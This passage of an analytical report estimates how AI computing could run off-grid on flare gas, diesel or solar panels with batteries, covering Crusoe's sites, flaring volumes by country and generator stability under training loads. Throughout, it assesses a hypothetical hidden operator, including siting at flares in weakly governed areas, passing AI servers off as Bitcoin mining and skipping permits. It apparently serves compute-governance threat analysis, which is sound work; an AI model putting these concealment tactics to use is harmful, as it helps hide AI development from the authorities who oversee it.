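If only 1% of the modules' 250 MW capacity had gone to AI, that 2.5 MW could still have powered about 2,500 H100-equivalents. The public record supports the claim that AI chips can run beside a well, but it contains no example of a large training run there.

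### Methane from flares and engines

Crusoe's environmental claims gave producers and regulators a reason to welcome its generators. According to ESG Review, the company's equipment burned up to 99.9% of the methane, compared with an average of 91.1% in flares, and cut carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) emissions by up to 68.6%. In 2021, Cunningham reported a reduction of 63%.

The number for flares is sound, because it matches aircraft measurements over three US oil regions, published in *Science* in 2022, that included unlit flares. Regulators had usually assumed 98%. The number for engines is more doubtful, because some methane passes through the cylinders unburned. The US Environmental Protection Agency's emission factors imply that about 0.5% escapes from "rich-burn" engines, which use just enough air to burn the fuel, and about 3% from "lean-burn" engines, which use extra air.

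Treating the gas as pure methane gives an estimate of its effect on the climate. Burning a kilogram produces 2.75 kg of carbon dioxide, and Brigham puts the warming effect of unburned methane at 84 times that of carbon dioxide over 20 years.

| Where the gas goes | Methane burned | CO2e per kilogram of gas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average flare | 91.1% | 10.0 kg |
| Lean-burn engine | 97% | 5.2 kg |
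| Flare that works as regulators assume | 98% | 4.4 kg |
| Rich-burn engine | 99.5% | 3.2 kg |
| Crusoe's best case | 99.9% | 2.8 kg |

In Crusoe's best case, emissions are 72% lower than from the average flare, so its claims are reasonable if its engines perform that well. A lean-burn engine cuts emissions by about half, but slightly increases them if it replaces a well-run flare.

### Why Crusoe moved to large campuses

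Bitcoin mining suits an oil field unusually well because each machine works alone, sends and receives very little data, and loses only a few minutes' income if the power fails for a few minutes. An AI customer, by contrast, pays for thousands of expensive chips that work together and expects them to be available.

A well's output also falls over time. A shale well often loses more than half its oil production in the first year, although the gas usually declines more slowly. Crusoe planned for this by adding and removing modules as the flow changed, which is easy with mining machines but awkward with a connected AI cluster. The composition of the gas can also change, particularly when the producer connects new wells to the same separator. A new pipeline can end the supply. *The World Bank 2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report Shows a Rise* (Patti, 2026) reports that US flaring fell by 7%,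 or 0.4 billion cubic meters, in 2025, largely because of added pipeline capacity in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. That much gas could have supplied about 170 MW.

Data links were another obstacle. Crusoe's presentation listed satellite links at 25 megabits per second, a microwave and fiber network at 600 megabits per second, and full fiber at 100 gigabits per second. A one-terabyte model takes 3.7 days to arrive by satellite at that speed, 3.7 hours over the microwave and fiber network, and 80 seconds over full fiber. Satellite services have become much faster since then.

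A model's text output needs far less capacity. If each of the 62 model copies at the 1 MW site generated 5,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes each, together they would send about 10 megabits per second, which even the old satellite link could carry. A hidden site could also receive its model on a hard drive. Slow links would mainly prevent it from sharing a training run with other sites or handling a lot of video.

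Scale probably mattered most. By June 2026, Crusoe had contracts for nearly 5,000 MW of AI capacity, about 20 times the capacity it had deployed on flare gas in seven years. Supplying that much power from wells that support 8 MW each would have taken more than 600 sites. An operator who wanted only 1 MW would not have this problem, and a group trying to disperse its computing would benefit from small, scattered sites. Both would still face falling gas output and the risk of a new pipeline.

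### Commercial sites on pipeline gas

The large off-grid data centers of 2026 mostly buy pipeline gas, which comes from thousands of wells, has been cleaned at a processing plant, and varies little in composition. These sites are therefore good evidence about running computers on gas generators, but they provide little evidence about relying on gas that would otherwise be flared.

The best known belong to Elon Musk's company xAI, near Memphis. In 2024 xAI brought in truck-mounted turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection, and its first facility, Colossus 1, was running within months. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* reports that Colossus 1 and 2 had 1,498 MW of gas turbines by mid-2026. At full output these would burn at least 300 million cubic feet a day, 50 times the XCL contract. xAI ran some turbines without permits and is still fighting legal challenges. Colossus 1 has since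 connected to the grid.

By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 behind-the-meter gas plants at US data centers, with a combined capacity of over 115,000 MW, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Only 4,900 MW was operating and another 15,800 MW was under construction, according to Cleanview, Thomas's research firm.

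Even 4,900 MW is surprisingly high, because in mid-2026 Thomas found only about 2,000 MW in operation, at four projects, and expected 2,800 to 3,200 MW by the end of the year. Either construction went faster than Thomas forecast or the later count includes more kinds of project. Many of the remaining projects may never be built. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes one, Fermi America's Project Matador, which its developer listed as under construction although satellite images had shown no noticeable activity for months.

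Equipment delays are one reason for the gap. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* reported in February 2026 that manufacturers quote waits of five to seven years for large turbines. Developers have turned to refurbished turbines, turbines derived from aircraft engines, and piston engines from a company that normally supplies cruise ships. One developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator.

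The queue for large turbines would hardly affect a hidden site, which would need engines of 1 to 3 MW. Oil companies already use gas engines of about that size to drive compressors, so there is a second-hand market. New ones may be harder to find, because a buyer who wants one generator is competing with customers who want hundreds. Among the projects Thomas tracks, Caterpillar has a third of the market, with more than 8,800 MW of permitted engines and small turbines.

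Off-grid power may also be unreliable. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, published in July 2026, describes a Virginia site whose turbines failed for 24 hours, leaving it on backup diesel generators. The large campus that Crusoe developed for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. These are two incidents among a handful of operating sites, and operators often fix early faults in new plants. But the incidents show that a well-funded company with expert staff can lose power for a day or more.

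An investor interviewed for Troutman's *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a law firm's report, put the reliability of a single gas plant at about 90%, while data center customers want 99.999%. At 90% the power is off for 876 hours a year, and at 99.999% for about five minutes. Spare generators close much of the gap. If each of n generators can carry the whole load and works a share a of the time, then

availability = 1 − (1 − a)^n

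If each generator is available 90% of the time, at least one of two will be available 99% of the time, and at least one of three 99.9%. These figures assume that the generators fail independently, but at a flare they all depend on the same gas. If the gas is available 98.5% of the time, three generators provide power only 98.4% of the time. A fourth would add almost nothing, and a tank of diesel would improve availability more.

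Pipeline gas is more dependable, but it has the same drawbacks as the grid for someone who wants to hide. A large new connection may also need official approval. In July 2026, New Mexico rejected a pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, a campus of about 2,500 MW. A hidden operator who wanted gas would therefore have more reason to look for a flare, preferably one that few officials visit.

### Where the flares are

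Producers flared 167 billion cubic meters (bcm) of gas in 2025, the most since 2019. At 4.5 MW per million cubic feet a day, that gas could have supplied about 73,000 MW, or 640 billion kilowatt-hours over the year. The World Bank's tracker gives the potential output as about four billion kilowatt-hours, which is too low by a factor of more than 100 and presumably a mistake.

*Russia, Iran lead surge in gas flaring* (Anyaogu, 2026) gives flaring volumes for groups of countries. *Global gas flare volumes rose by 6% in 2025 to 167 bcm* (Enerdata, 2026) reports that Russia accounts for 18% of the global total and the nine largest flaring countries for 83%. Subtraction gives approximate figures for the others.

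| Country | Flared in 2025 | Power it could support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 30 bcm | 13,000 MW |
| Iran and Iraq | 54 bcm | 23,000 MW |
| Venezuela and Mexico | About 24 bcm | 10,000 MW |
| Libya and Algeria | At least 18 bcm | 8,000 MW |
| Nigeria | 6.6 bcm | 2,900 MW |
| United States | About 5 bcm | 2,000 MW |
| Rest of the world | About 28 bcm | 12,000 MW |

These are satellite estimates, and government figures tend to be lower. For instance, Russia's statistics office reported 25.1 bcm of associated gas, and Nigeria's regulator reported 6.08 bcm.

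Satellites detect about 10,000 flares a year, according to the World Bank's *Global Gas Flaring Data*. The average flare therefore burns about 17 million cubic meters of gas a year, enough to generate 7 MW of electricity. A few very large flares raise the average, so a typical flare is smaller, but thousands of flares could probably each support a 1 MW site.

Few figures have been published for individual flares in weakly governed areas. The most detailed come from Rudaw, which counted 45 flaring locations in Iraq's semi-autonomous Kurdistan Region in 2023. Together they burned 1.4 bcm, an average of 13 MW each.

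| Location | Flared in 2023 | Power it could support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atrush and Sarsang fields | 263 million cubic meters | 114 MW |
| Baadre field | 146 million cubic meters | 64 MW |
| Sarqala field | 47 million cubic meters | 21 MW |
| A refinery in Sulaimani province | 24.5 million cubic meters | 11 MW |

Even the refinery flared enough gas to power the 10 MW site. The Kurdistan Region has a working government, but both it and Baghdad claim Makhmour, the district with the most flaring in Erbil province.

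Libya's flares are also large. Businessfront reports that a single compressor at the North Al-Duffa field recovered 20 million cubic feet of gas a day in 2025, enough to generate about 90 MW. In Syria, flaring rose by 35% in 2019 while oil production stayed flat, according to the World Bank (2020), probably because war had damaged the equipment that would have captured the gas.

### Who controls the gas

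An operator could find a large enough flare fairly easily but would have more trouble getting permission to use it. Oil-field workers visit the separators and would notice a generator attached to the flare line. The operator would need the consent of whoever runs the field and, in many of these places, of whoever holds the land around it.

The operator of an oil field and the authority that controls the territory are often different. Subsidiaries of Libya's National Oil Corporation run many of that country's fields, but forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar have for years held most of the territory with the oil. In the Kurdistan Region, private companies work under licenses from the regional government. One of them, Norway's DNO, has already cut flaring at its Peshkabir field by two-thirds. In 2024, GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, described an oil region in eastern Syria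 divided between the government and Kurdish-led forces. That government fell in December 2024, and any private arrangement with its officials would have lost its value.

An operator could tell the field's owner that the containers are a Bitcoin mine. Crusoe used similar modules for mining and AI, and an oil company that wants to get rid of its gas has little reason to look inside. This would hide the site's purpose but not its existence. In a well-regulated country, the gas sale would leave records because it determines the producer's royalties and taxes. Anyone who inspected the site and could tell mining machines from AI servers could also discover its purpose.

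An armed group would require less paperwork, but it could raise its price at any time or take the chips. A thousand AI chips are worth tens of millions of dollars, and an operator in hiding could not go to court to get them back.

Either arrangement also lasts only as long as the producer has no better use for the gas. Libya's National Oil Corporation cut its flaring by about 100 million cubic feet a day in 2025, according to Libya Update's *The National Oil Corporation reduces the burning of 100 million cubic feet* (2026). That gas could have run 450 MW of computing. An operator using one of those flares would have had to buy diesel or move to another field and negotiate with new people there.

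## Solar panels with batteries

Once its panels and batteries are in place, a solar site could run for years with few deliveries, whereas diesel has to be brought in by tanker and flare gas requires the consent of whoever controls the well. But AI hardware also runs at night and through cloudy weeks, so the panels must be able to produce several times the computers' load at midday, and batteries must store much of that energy.

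### From sunlight to steady power

A solar panel is a sheet of silicon cells under glass. Light frees electrons in the silicon, and an electric field inside each cell pushes them in one direction, which produces direct current. Manufacturers rate panels by their output in sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter with the cells at 25 °C, so panels rated at 1 MW produce that much only in strong sun and cool conditions.

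Engineers measure a location's sunshine in "peak sun-hours", the number of hours of sunlight at 1,000 watts per square metre that would deliver the same energy as the actual day. A desert might have eight on a summer day and four on a winter day.

While the sun is up, the panels power the computers directly and charge the batteries with the surplus. Once the batteries are full, the control system reduces the panels' output, and the site loses the surplus. At night the batteries supply all the power. Most new stationary systems use lithium iron phosphate cells, which are heavy but durable and return about 90% of the energy that goes into them.

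### Sizing a system for 1 MW

The first step is to work out what the panels produce:

daily output = rated power × peak sun-hours × (1 − losses)

The US Southwest gets more than six peak sun-hours a day, according to North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*. Newkirk and colleagues' 2026 model subtracts 14% from output for dirt, shade, wiring and mismatched panels. Each megawatt of panels therefore produces about 5.2 MWh on an average day.

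The 1 MW site uses 24 MWh a day. In winter, about 16 hours of each day have too little sun to run it, so the batteries must deliver 16 MWh. Charging them takes 18 MWh because of the 10% loss. Including the 8 MWh the site uses directly, the panels must generate 26 MWh a day, which takes 5 MW of panels.

A system with 5 MW of panels and 16 MWh of batteries would work if every day were average. To get through cloudy spells, it needs

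battery capacity = energy for one night + days of cloud × daily shortfall

If five winter days in a row had only three peak sun-hours each, the 5 MW of panels would produce 13 MWh a day, half of what the site needs. The shortfall would reach 65 MWh by the end of the fifth day, and the site would need 81 MWh of batteries, including 16 MWh for the night.

Adding panels is cheaper than adding batteries. With 9 MW of panels, the site would produce 23 MWh on each of those days and need only 30 MWh of batteries. At Newkirk and colleagues' prices, the additional 4 MW of panels costs about $3.6 million and saves $14 million of batteries. Designers of off-grid systems therefore buy far more panels than an average day requires. On an average day, 9 MW of panels could produce 46 MWh, which is 20 MWh more than the site could use.

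### A model of 4,317 American sites

Newkirk and colleagues' study is the most detailed public estimate of what solar power for AI would cost. They divided the continental United States into 4,317 hexagons and modeled a data center in the middle of each, usually with 100,000 H100s training around the clock. For every hour of a year, the model calculates the load from the chips and their cooling, the output of sun-tracking panels, and the charge left in the batteries. It then searches for the cheapest combination of panels and batteries that meets the full load in at least 99% of hours over 25 years, allowing for aging and one battery replacement. All costs are in 2022 dollars.

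Solar power with batteries costs from $150 per MWh in the most reliably sunny places to $1,100 on Washington State's Olympic Peninsula. Annual sunshine is a poor guide to the cost. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California both average about five peak sun-hours a day, yet the power costs $210 per MWh in Colorado and $610 in northern California.

The worst five days of the year account for most of the difference. The system has to be large enough to get through them, and much of that equipment is not needed for the rest of the year. An operator choosing a location would therefore care less about total sunlight than about how long periods of low sunlight last.

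The model probably underestimates this problem because it uses a "typical" weather year assembled from ordinary months. When the researchers redesigned the systems at 28 sites for each real year from 2010 to 2023, the average cost rose by 4.5% at the median site. In a few bad years, however, meeting the target required a system that cost over $200 per MWh more than the typical-year design. An operator who built for typical weather would lose power for much more than 1% of such a year.

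Running the whole site on direct current reduces the cost of power. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, but a conventional site uses inverters to convert the panels' output to alternating current, then converts it back inside each server. About 83% of the panels' output reaches the computers at a conventional site, compared with about 90% at an all-direct-current site, which also needs no inverters. For a site in West Texas, direct current reduces the cost from $330 per MWh to $270. The average saving across the country is $90 per MWh, or 18%, which implies average costs of about $500 with alternating current and $410 with direct current.

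A hidden operator might not get that saving. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers don't yet sell some of the protective equipment for large direct-current systems, and that most electricians know only alternating current. The problem is smaller at 1 MW or less, where the panels, batteries and computers can share a single low-voltage circuit. This layout costs 2% to 4% less than the one a large campus needs.

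Apart from that small saving, the cost per MWh hardly changes with the size of the site. Gas plants become much cheaper per MWh as they grow, so solar compares best with gas at small sites. But the model's solar cost is flat partly because it uses the prices utilities pay for large solar farms at sites of every size. Someone buying a few truckloads of panels would pay more per panel.

The study's main finding is that direct-current solar is the cheapest option in 85% of locations, once the computing lost while waiting for power is counted. Newkirk and colleagues assume that a solar site takes two years to build, a gas plant about four and a grid connection two and a half to five. Solar wouldn't have this speed advantage at a hidden 1 MW site, whose operators could install a diesel generator in weeks.

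### What the three reference sites would need

The study details one design for 50,000 chips in the southern California desert, with 447 MW of panels and 1,056 MWh of batteries. The chips and their cooling would draw about 50 MW on average, so each megawatt of load needs 9 MW of panels and 21 MWh of batteries. The calculation above gave 30 MWh of batteries for the same panels, partly because it allowed no hours without full power, while a 99% target allows 88 such hours a year.

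Panels and batteries account for almost all of the cost, so the equipment needed at a cloudier site can be estimated from the cost of power there. At the study's prices, the desert design costs roughly $170 per MWh. The average US location, at $410, should therefore need about 2.4 times as much equipment, or 21 MW of panels and 50 MWh of batteries for each megawatt. This is plausible, because on a day with only one peak sun-hour these panels would produce 18 MWh, and the batteries could cover the shortfall for about four such days. The mix of panels and batteries could vary a good deal for the same cost.

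The table uses the study's figure of 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels. Each container is a shipping-container battery that holds 3.9 MWh and weighs 38 tons.

| Average load | Climate | Panels | Batteries | Battery containers | Land for panels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 kW | Desert | 0.9 MW | 2.1 MWh | 1 | 4 acres |
| 100 kW | Cloudier | 2.1 MW | 5 MWh | 2 | 9 acres |
| 1 MW | Desert | 9 MW | 21 MWh | 6 | 38 acres |
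| 1 MW | Cloudier | 21 MW | 50 MWh | 13 | 88 acres |
| 10 MW | Desert | 90 MW | 210 MWh | 54 | 380 acres |
| 10 MW | Cloudier | 210 MW | 500 MWh | 129 | 880 acres |

The 100 kW desert site would fit on three American football fields. The 10 MW site in a cloudier place would be slightly larger than New York's Central Park, and neither a fence nor a roof could hide it from above.

The 1 MW desert site needs about 15,000 large panels. The panels and batteries would fill roughly 30 trucks, and the frames and cables several more. A diesel site of the same size needs 30 tankers of fuel in less than six months. Most of a solar site's deliveries come before it opens, so an embargo on panels or batteries would have little effect on a site already running.

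The operator also has to pay for the solar equipment up front. At the study's prices, the equipment for the 1 MW desert site costs about $14 million, compared with $3.2 million a year for diesel at the untaxed December price. The levelized costs above assume that the site runs for 25 years. If the operator had to abandon it after three years, the equipment alone would have cost about $540 for each MWh delivered.

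### Adding a little fuel

Solar panels and batteries can supply most of a site's electricity fairly cheaply, but the last few percent requires a great deal of equipment unless a generator supplies it. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* summarizes a study of such hybrids, published in December 2024 by staff from the payments company Stripe, the software company Paces and the developer Scale Microgrids, who modeled thousands of combinations of panels, batteries and gas generators. Per MWh, a system with 44% solar power cost nearly the same as one that ran only on gas, and a system with 90% cost $23 more than the gas-only system.

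The 90% design attracted the most interest. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, argues for building it. Reinhardt says the 10% from gas covers the rare long stretches of poor sun, which would otherwise require a lot of expensive batteries. A 500 MW example in the paper has 19.7 square miles of panels, or about 25 acres per megawatt of load, a third less than the all-solar desert site needs.

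In the earlier example of five cloudy days, the 1 MW site with 5 MW of panels and 16 MWh of batteries fell 65 MWh short. A diesel generator could cover that shortfall with about 17,600 liters of fuel, or half a tanker, which would cost $24,000 at the untaxed December price. Covering it without fuel would require another 4 MW of panels and 14 MWh of batteries, which would cost about $7.5 million.

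Generating 10% of the 1 MW site's electricity for a year, or 876 MWh, takes about 237,000 liters of diesel. That is seven tankers, compared with nearly 70 if the site ran on diesel alone. A 100 kW site would need one tanker about every 18 months, while the 10 MW site would still need 68 a year.

Most of that fuel would burn in winter, but the operator could buy it at any time. A year's supply for the 1 MW site would fit in ten shipping tank containers, so the site could run that long without a fuel delivery.

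Running at full load for 876 hours a year, the engine would also take more than eight years to need its first overhaul, compared with ten months for a generator that runs constantly. However, 876 hours a year is still too many for a standby rating, so the operator would want a prime-rated generator.

A hybrid might suit a cloudier place even better, because covering the worst days accounts for more of the cost there. But where winter is dark for months, the generator would have to supply much more than 10% or the operator would need far more panels. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) considers hydrogen for this seasonal mismatch. A site could use surplus solar power in summer to make hydrogen and turn it back into electricity in winter, but it would lose more than half of the energy. Storing a few more tanks of diesel would be much simpler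 for a small site.

### Crusoe's solar site in Nevada

In August 2025, Reinhardt knew of no data center that ran mainly on its own solar panels and batteries. The paper proposed a series of trials, first with cryptocurrency machines in place of AI chips, then with 1 MW of AI hardware for several months, then with 10 MW and finally with 100 MW.

Crusoe, which had built its business on flare gas, was already running something close to the 1 MW trial. In June 2025, it announced a solar-powered AI site on the campus of Redwood Materials, a battery recycler in Sparks, Nevada (Crusoe, 2025). The site's batteries come from used electric cars and hold 63 MWh. The computers are in portable modules that Crusoe calls Spark.

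Latitude Media's *Crusoe and Redwood Materials are powering a data center* describes a 1 MW trial with two modules of Nvidia A100 and B200 chips, 20 acres of panels and about 10 acres of batteries. Energy Connects' *Crusoe, Redwood Partner on Data Center Powered by Used Batteries* (2025) gives the number of chips as 2,000.

Accounts of the site differ on important points. Both companies refer to four modules rather than two. They also call the system a "12 MW" microgrid. Data Center Frontier's *Redwood and Crusoe Power AI with Circular Energy* applies that figure to the panels, while ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator* applies it to the batteries. The 20 acres could fit 12 MW of panels because the solar company Erthos laid them directly on the ground, without the usual gaps between rows. At Newkirk and colleagues' spacing, the same area would hold only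 about 5 MW.

Crusoe (2026) reported in March that the system had been available 99.2% of the time over seven months, which means about 41 hours of downtime. Neither company has explained the cause. ESS News notes that most data centers want at least 99.9% availability. Crusoe says its cloud service reached that level by using the grid as a backup, so the site was not fully islanded.

Even so, 99.2% is encouraging for solar-powered AI, and slightly better than the target in Newkirk and colleagues' model. The seven months probably included the shortest days of the year. But the figure comes from companies that sell this equipment, and the site had a lot of storage. Its 63 MWh would run a 1 MW load for two and a half days without sun, three times as long as the batteries in the southern California design would last. The load may have been higher than 1 MW by the end of the period, but Crusoe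 hasn't published the load.

Crusoe is now adding 20 modules, bringing the total to 24 and the demand to 20 MW, according to ESS News. The companies present this as an expansion on the same energy system. But at 20 MW, the batteries would last about three hours. Even if the site has 12 MW of panels, they would produce about 60 MWh on a good day, while the computers would use 480 MWh. Unless Redwood adds far more panels, the grid will have to supply most of the electricity, and the expanded site will provide little evidence about off-grid power.

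The used batteries matter to a hidden operator because they don't have to come from a battery manufacturer. Redwood handles 20,000 MWh of batteries a year, equivalent to 250,000 cars at 80 kWh each. If the packs still held three-quarters of their original capacity, the 1 MW desert site would need about 350 of them.

Making packs from different cars work together would be difficult, though, because they age at different rates. Redwood developed its own electronics and software to draw the right amount of power from each pack, and it monitors the packs and replaces weak ones. Latitude Media reports that battery experts are generally skeptical of reused packs at large scale because testing old cells is slow and expensive.

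### Larger and smaller examples

Off-grid solar already works at a much larger scale for other purposes. MAOWCE's *The largest off grid solar and battery project in the world* (2026) reports that a tourist development on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast has powered its hotels, airport, desalination and cooling with 340 MW of panels and 1,227 MWh of batteries since September. At 9 MW of panels per megawatt of load, the same equipment could run about 38 MW of AI hardware.

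At the other extreme, *We built a solar data center on a farm*, by the blogger benbyfax, describes a system with a single RTX 4090, a powerful gaming chip that can also run AI models. It had batteries and a gas generator as backup, and most of the time it needed only six panels. Powering a few chips this way is a hobby project. Sites between these extremes are difficult because they need acres of land and truckloads of batteries but have no utility-scale contractor to install them.

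### Computing only in daylight

An operator could avoid most of the storage cost by turning the chips off at night. About 2 MW of panels would run the 1 MW site for eight hours on a sunny day, with a small battery to cover passing clouds and give the computers time to save their work. The panels would cost less than $2 million, so the operator would save about $12 million compared with the full desert system.

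Leaving the chips idle for 16 hours a day would cost the operator more in one year than the $12 million saved on equipment. Newkirk and colleagues value an hour of H100 time at $2.40, the rental price in May 2025. At that price, the idle time of 1,000 chips is worth $38,400 a day, or $14 million a year.

But a hidden operator that can't rent out its chips without revealing them doesn't lose $2.40 an hour when they are idle. It mostly loses time, because a 30-day training run would take 90 days at eight hours a day. A group with plenty of chips and little money, or one that had acquired its chips illegally, might accept that delay. An operator racing a competitor or expecting a raid would be less likely to accept it.

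Slowing down in bad weather is a better compromise. During the five cloudy days in the earlier example, the small system with 5 MW of panels produced half the energy the site needed. If the operator ran the chips at half power for those days, the site would need no extra panels, batteries or fuel, and would lose two and a half days' worth of computing. Newkirk and colleagues' model treats any hour below full load as a failure, so it overestimates costs for an operator who can slow down.

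### Dust, heat and aging

A solar site needs maintenance even though it has few moving parts. Dust is the main problem in deserts. In the dustiest parts of the Middle East, it can cut panel output by about half a percent every day. After a month without cleaning, the loss would match what Newkirk and colleagues allow for dirt, shade and wiring together. The surplus panels would make up for this on ordinary days, but the site would run short sooner in a cloudy spell. Cleaning 15,000 panels takes a crew with brushes or water, or machines that somebody has to maintain.

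Panels lose roughly 0.35% of their output for each degree above 25 °C, so a panel at 65 °C, which is common on a desert afternoon, loses about 14%. Batteries also age about twice as fast with every 10 °C rise, so they need their own cooling, which the site has to power.

In Newkirk and colleagues' model, the batteries age slowly because they are so large for their load that they discharge gently and are full more than a quarter of the time. The southern California batteries lose only 12% of their capacity by year 13, when the model replaces them all. Replacing only the lost capacity would cut the total cost of power by about 8%. Erthos's chief executive says in Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* that batteries last about 20 years, but large batteries of this type haven't existed long enough to confirm this. A hidden site that ran for five years would probably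 never have to replace its batteries.

Faults at a solar site tend to be less serious than faults in a generator. A broken panel reduces the site's output by a tiny fraction. A failed inverter is worse, because a 1 MW site might have only three or four for its batteries, so the operator would need a spare on hand.

### Time to build

Newkirk and colleagues base their two-year estimate on large solar farms and include permits, design and testing. The Stripe study estimates that 12 to 18 months is possible. Redwood Materials' *Redwood and Crusoe expand compute to 7x scale* reports that Crusoe's site took just under four months. But Redwood already owned the land and the batteries, and laying panels on the ground is faster than mounting them on frames.

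The operator of a hidden 1 MW site could skip the permits but would have to find a crew willing to install thousands of panels. If construction also took four months, an operator in a hurry could run the chips on diesel in the meantime, using about 22 tankers of fuel, and then keep the generator as a backup.

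## Keeping a small isolated power supply steady under AI workloads

A site with plenty of fuel can still lose power. Its cables store no electricity, so the generator has to produce as much power as the site uses at every moment. When the load suddenly rises, the extra energy comes first from the spinning parts of the engine and alternator, which slow down until the governor adds fuel. When the load falls, they speed up. The frequency of the current changes with their speed, and the voltage also shifts until a regulator corrects it. If the frequency or voltage moves too far, protective equipment disconnects the generator.

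The frequency starts to change at a rate of

f × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the change in load and S is the generator's rated capacity. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning parts could supply the rated power. In a 2.5 MW diesel set with an H of one second, a 500 kW jump in load makes the frequency fall from 60 hertz at 6 hertz per second, so it is 1% too low after a tenth of a second. On a public grid, thousands of generators share the change and nobody notices 500 kW.

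### Why training makes the load swing

Chips that train a model together work in step. Each computes on its own share of the data, then all of them pause to combine their results before the next round. A chip draws close to its full power while computing and close to its idle power while waiting. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements from a large training job on racks of H100s, in which the power swings were strongest at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second.

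Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) report in *EasyRider* that a pause cuts an H100's power by 80% almost instantly. They estimate that a job on 50,000 chips might drop from 35 MW to 7 MW. The same proportional drop at the 1 MW site would take the chips from 700 kW to 140 kW, a swing of 560 kW, while the cooling load would stay about the same.

Hourly averages don't show rapid swings in power. Newkirk and colleagues treat training as a nearly constant load, which is right for estimating fuel use, but they note that a single node's power can jump by thousands of watts within milliseconds. Unless the operator smooths these swings, training probably counts as a varying load under the generator ratings described earlier, so the 2,000 kW Cummins set could carry an average of only 1,280 kW.

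Running a finished model (inference) strains the power supply much less than training one. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not create similar electrical patterns. The 62 model copies at the 1 MW site would start and finish at different times, so most of their ups and downs would cancel out. Commercial inference does follow a daily cycle, but it is slow enough for any generator to follow. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) puts the load at 90% to 100% of capacity in business hours and 45% to 50% in the early morning.

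Bitcoin mining is even easier to power, because the machines draw steady power and the operator can switch some of them off if a generator fails. Crusoe's years of mining on flare gas are therefore weak evidence that the same generators could support a training run.

### How engines, turbines and batteries respond

When the load on a turbocharged engine jumps, the governor adds fuel almost at once, but the turbocharger takes longer to speed up and deliver more air. CIMAC's *Transient Response Behaviour of Gas Engines* (2011), a position paper from an international council of engine makers and users, explains that this lag matters less for diesels because they can burn a good deal of extra fuel in the air they already have before they start to smoke.

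The international standard ISO 8528-5 sets the load steps for testing generator sets. Caterpillar's *Transient Performance Specifications for Diesel Generator Sets* lists these steps for a 2,500 kVA machine, which normally supplies 2,000 kW. The load rises from zero to 37% of capacity, then to 63%, 84% and 100%, in steps of about 740, 520, 420 and 320 kW. In the standard's class G3, which many data centers specify, a diesel's frequency may fall by up to 7% but must recover within three seconds, according to Kohler's *ISO 8528-5 and Generator Transient Performance*.

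A tighter frequency limit permits only much smaller load steps. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids*, simulated a 2.5 MVA diesel site where the frequency was allowed to move by only 1%. The largest safe step was between 192 and 381 kW, depending on the generator's inertia and governor settings. For a pause followed by a restart, it was only 135 to 282 kW, because the governor may still be responding to the first change when the second arrives. At 560 watts per chip, the load would change by that much if about 240 to 500 of the 1 MW site's 1,000 H100s paused at once.

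The right limit for a hidden site is probably between these two. Most server power supplies accept about 47 to 63 hertz, so a site with no other customers could let the frequency move by more than 1%. But the ISO test lets the engine settle after each load step, whereas a training run may repeat the step every few seconds for weeks. One 2,000 kW diesel might survive a training run at the 1 MW site, but with very little margin.

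Gas engines usually cope less well with sudden increases in load. Extra fuel makes the mixture in the cylinders too rich, and near full load it starts to "knock", or ignite at the wrong moment. Piller's *Let's talk behind-the-meter (island) power for AI Data Centres* (2025) says that a typical medium-speed gas engine at 90% load can take an instant increase of only about 1% of its rating. Piller sells equipment to solve this problem, so its figure may be pessimistic. By contrast, Caterpillar offers a 2.6 MW gas generator set that can go from zero to full load in one step, but sells it for emergency standby, not year-round use.

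The gap is partly a design choice. CIMAC explains that the most efficient gas engines use lean mixtures and large turbochargers, both of which slow their response. Propane-rich well gas also makes knocking more likely, so a flare-gas site could have the most trouble powering AI training, even when the well supplies plenty of gas.

Large turbines respond even more slowly. Ghosh and colleagues put their ramp rate at 10% to 15% of load per minute, compared with more than 100% for gas engines. They simulated a 300 MW off-grid site whose training load swung between 200 and 300 MW. With just enough turbines to meet the peak, the frequency reached 61.5 hertz. Adding two more turbines helped, but they still advise against running AI on turbines alone. The load swings also twist the turbine shafts. O'Neil (2026), in *Evaluating Mixed Energy Resources To Meet Dynamic Power Demand of Data Centers*,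 warns that this raises maintenance costs and leads to early retirement.

A battery has no heavy parts to speed up or slow down. Its inverter changes the output electronically, within about a tenth of a second in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison. How well it steadies the supply depends heavily on its control software. A "grid-following" inverter copies the frequency that another machine sets, while a "grid-forming" inverter sets the frequency itself. When they added 50 MVA of grid-following batteries to the turbines, the large swings continued. A site running entirely on grid-forming batteries and solar panels stayed between 59.9 and 60.25 hertz.

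A solar site already needs batteries for the night, and they can also keep the power supply steady at almost no extra cost. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, placing a small share of the batteries near the computers, with grid-forming inverters, changes the cost of energy by 1% or less.

### Smoothing the load and what it costs

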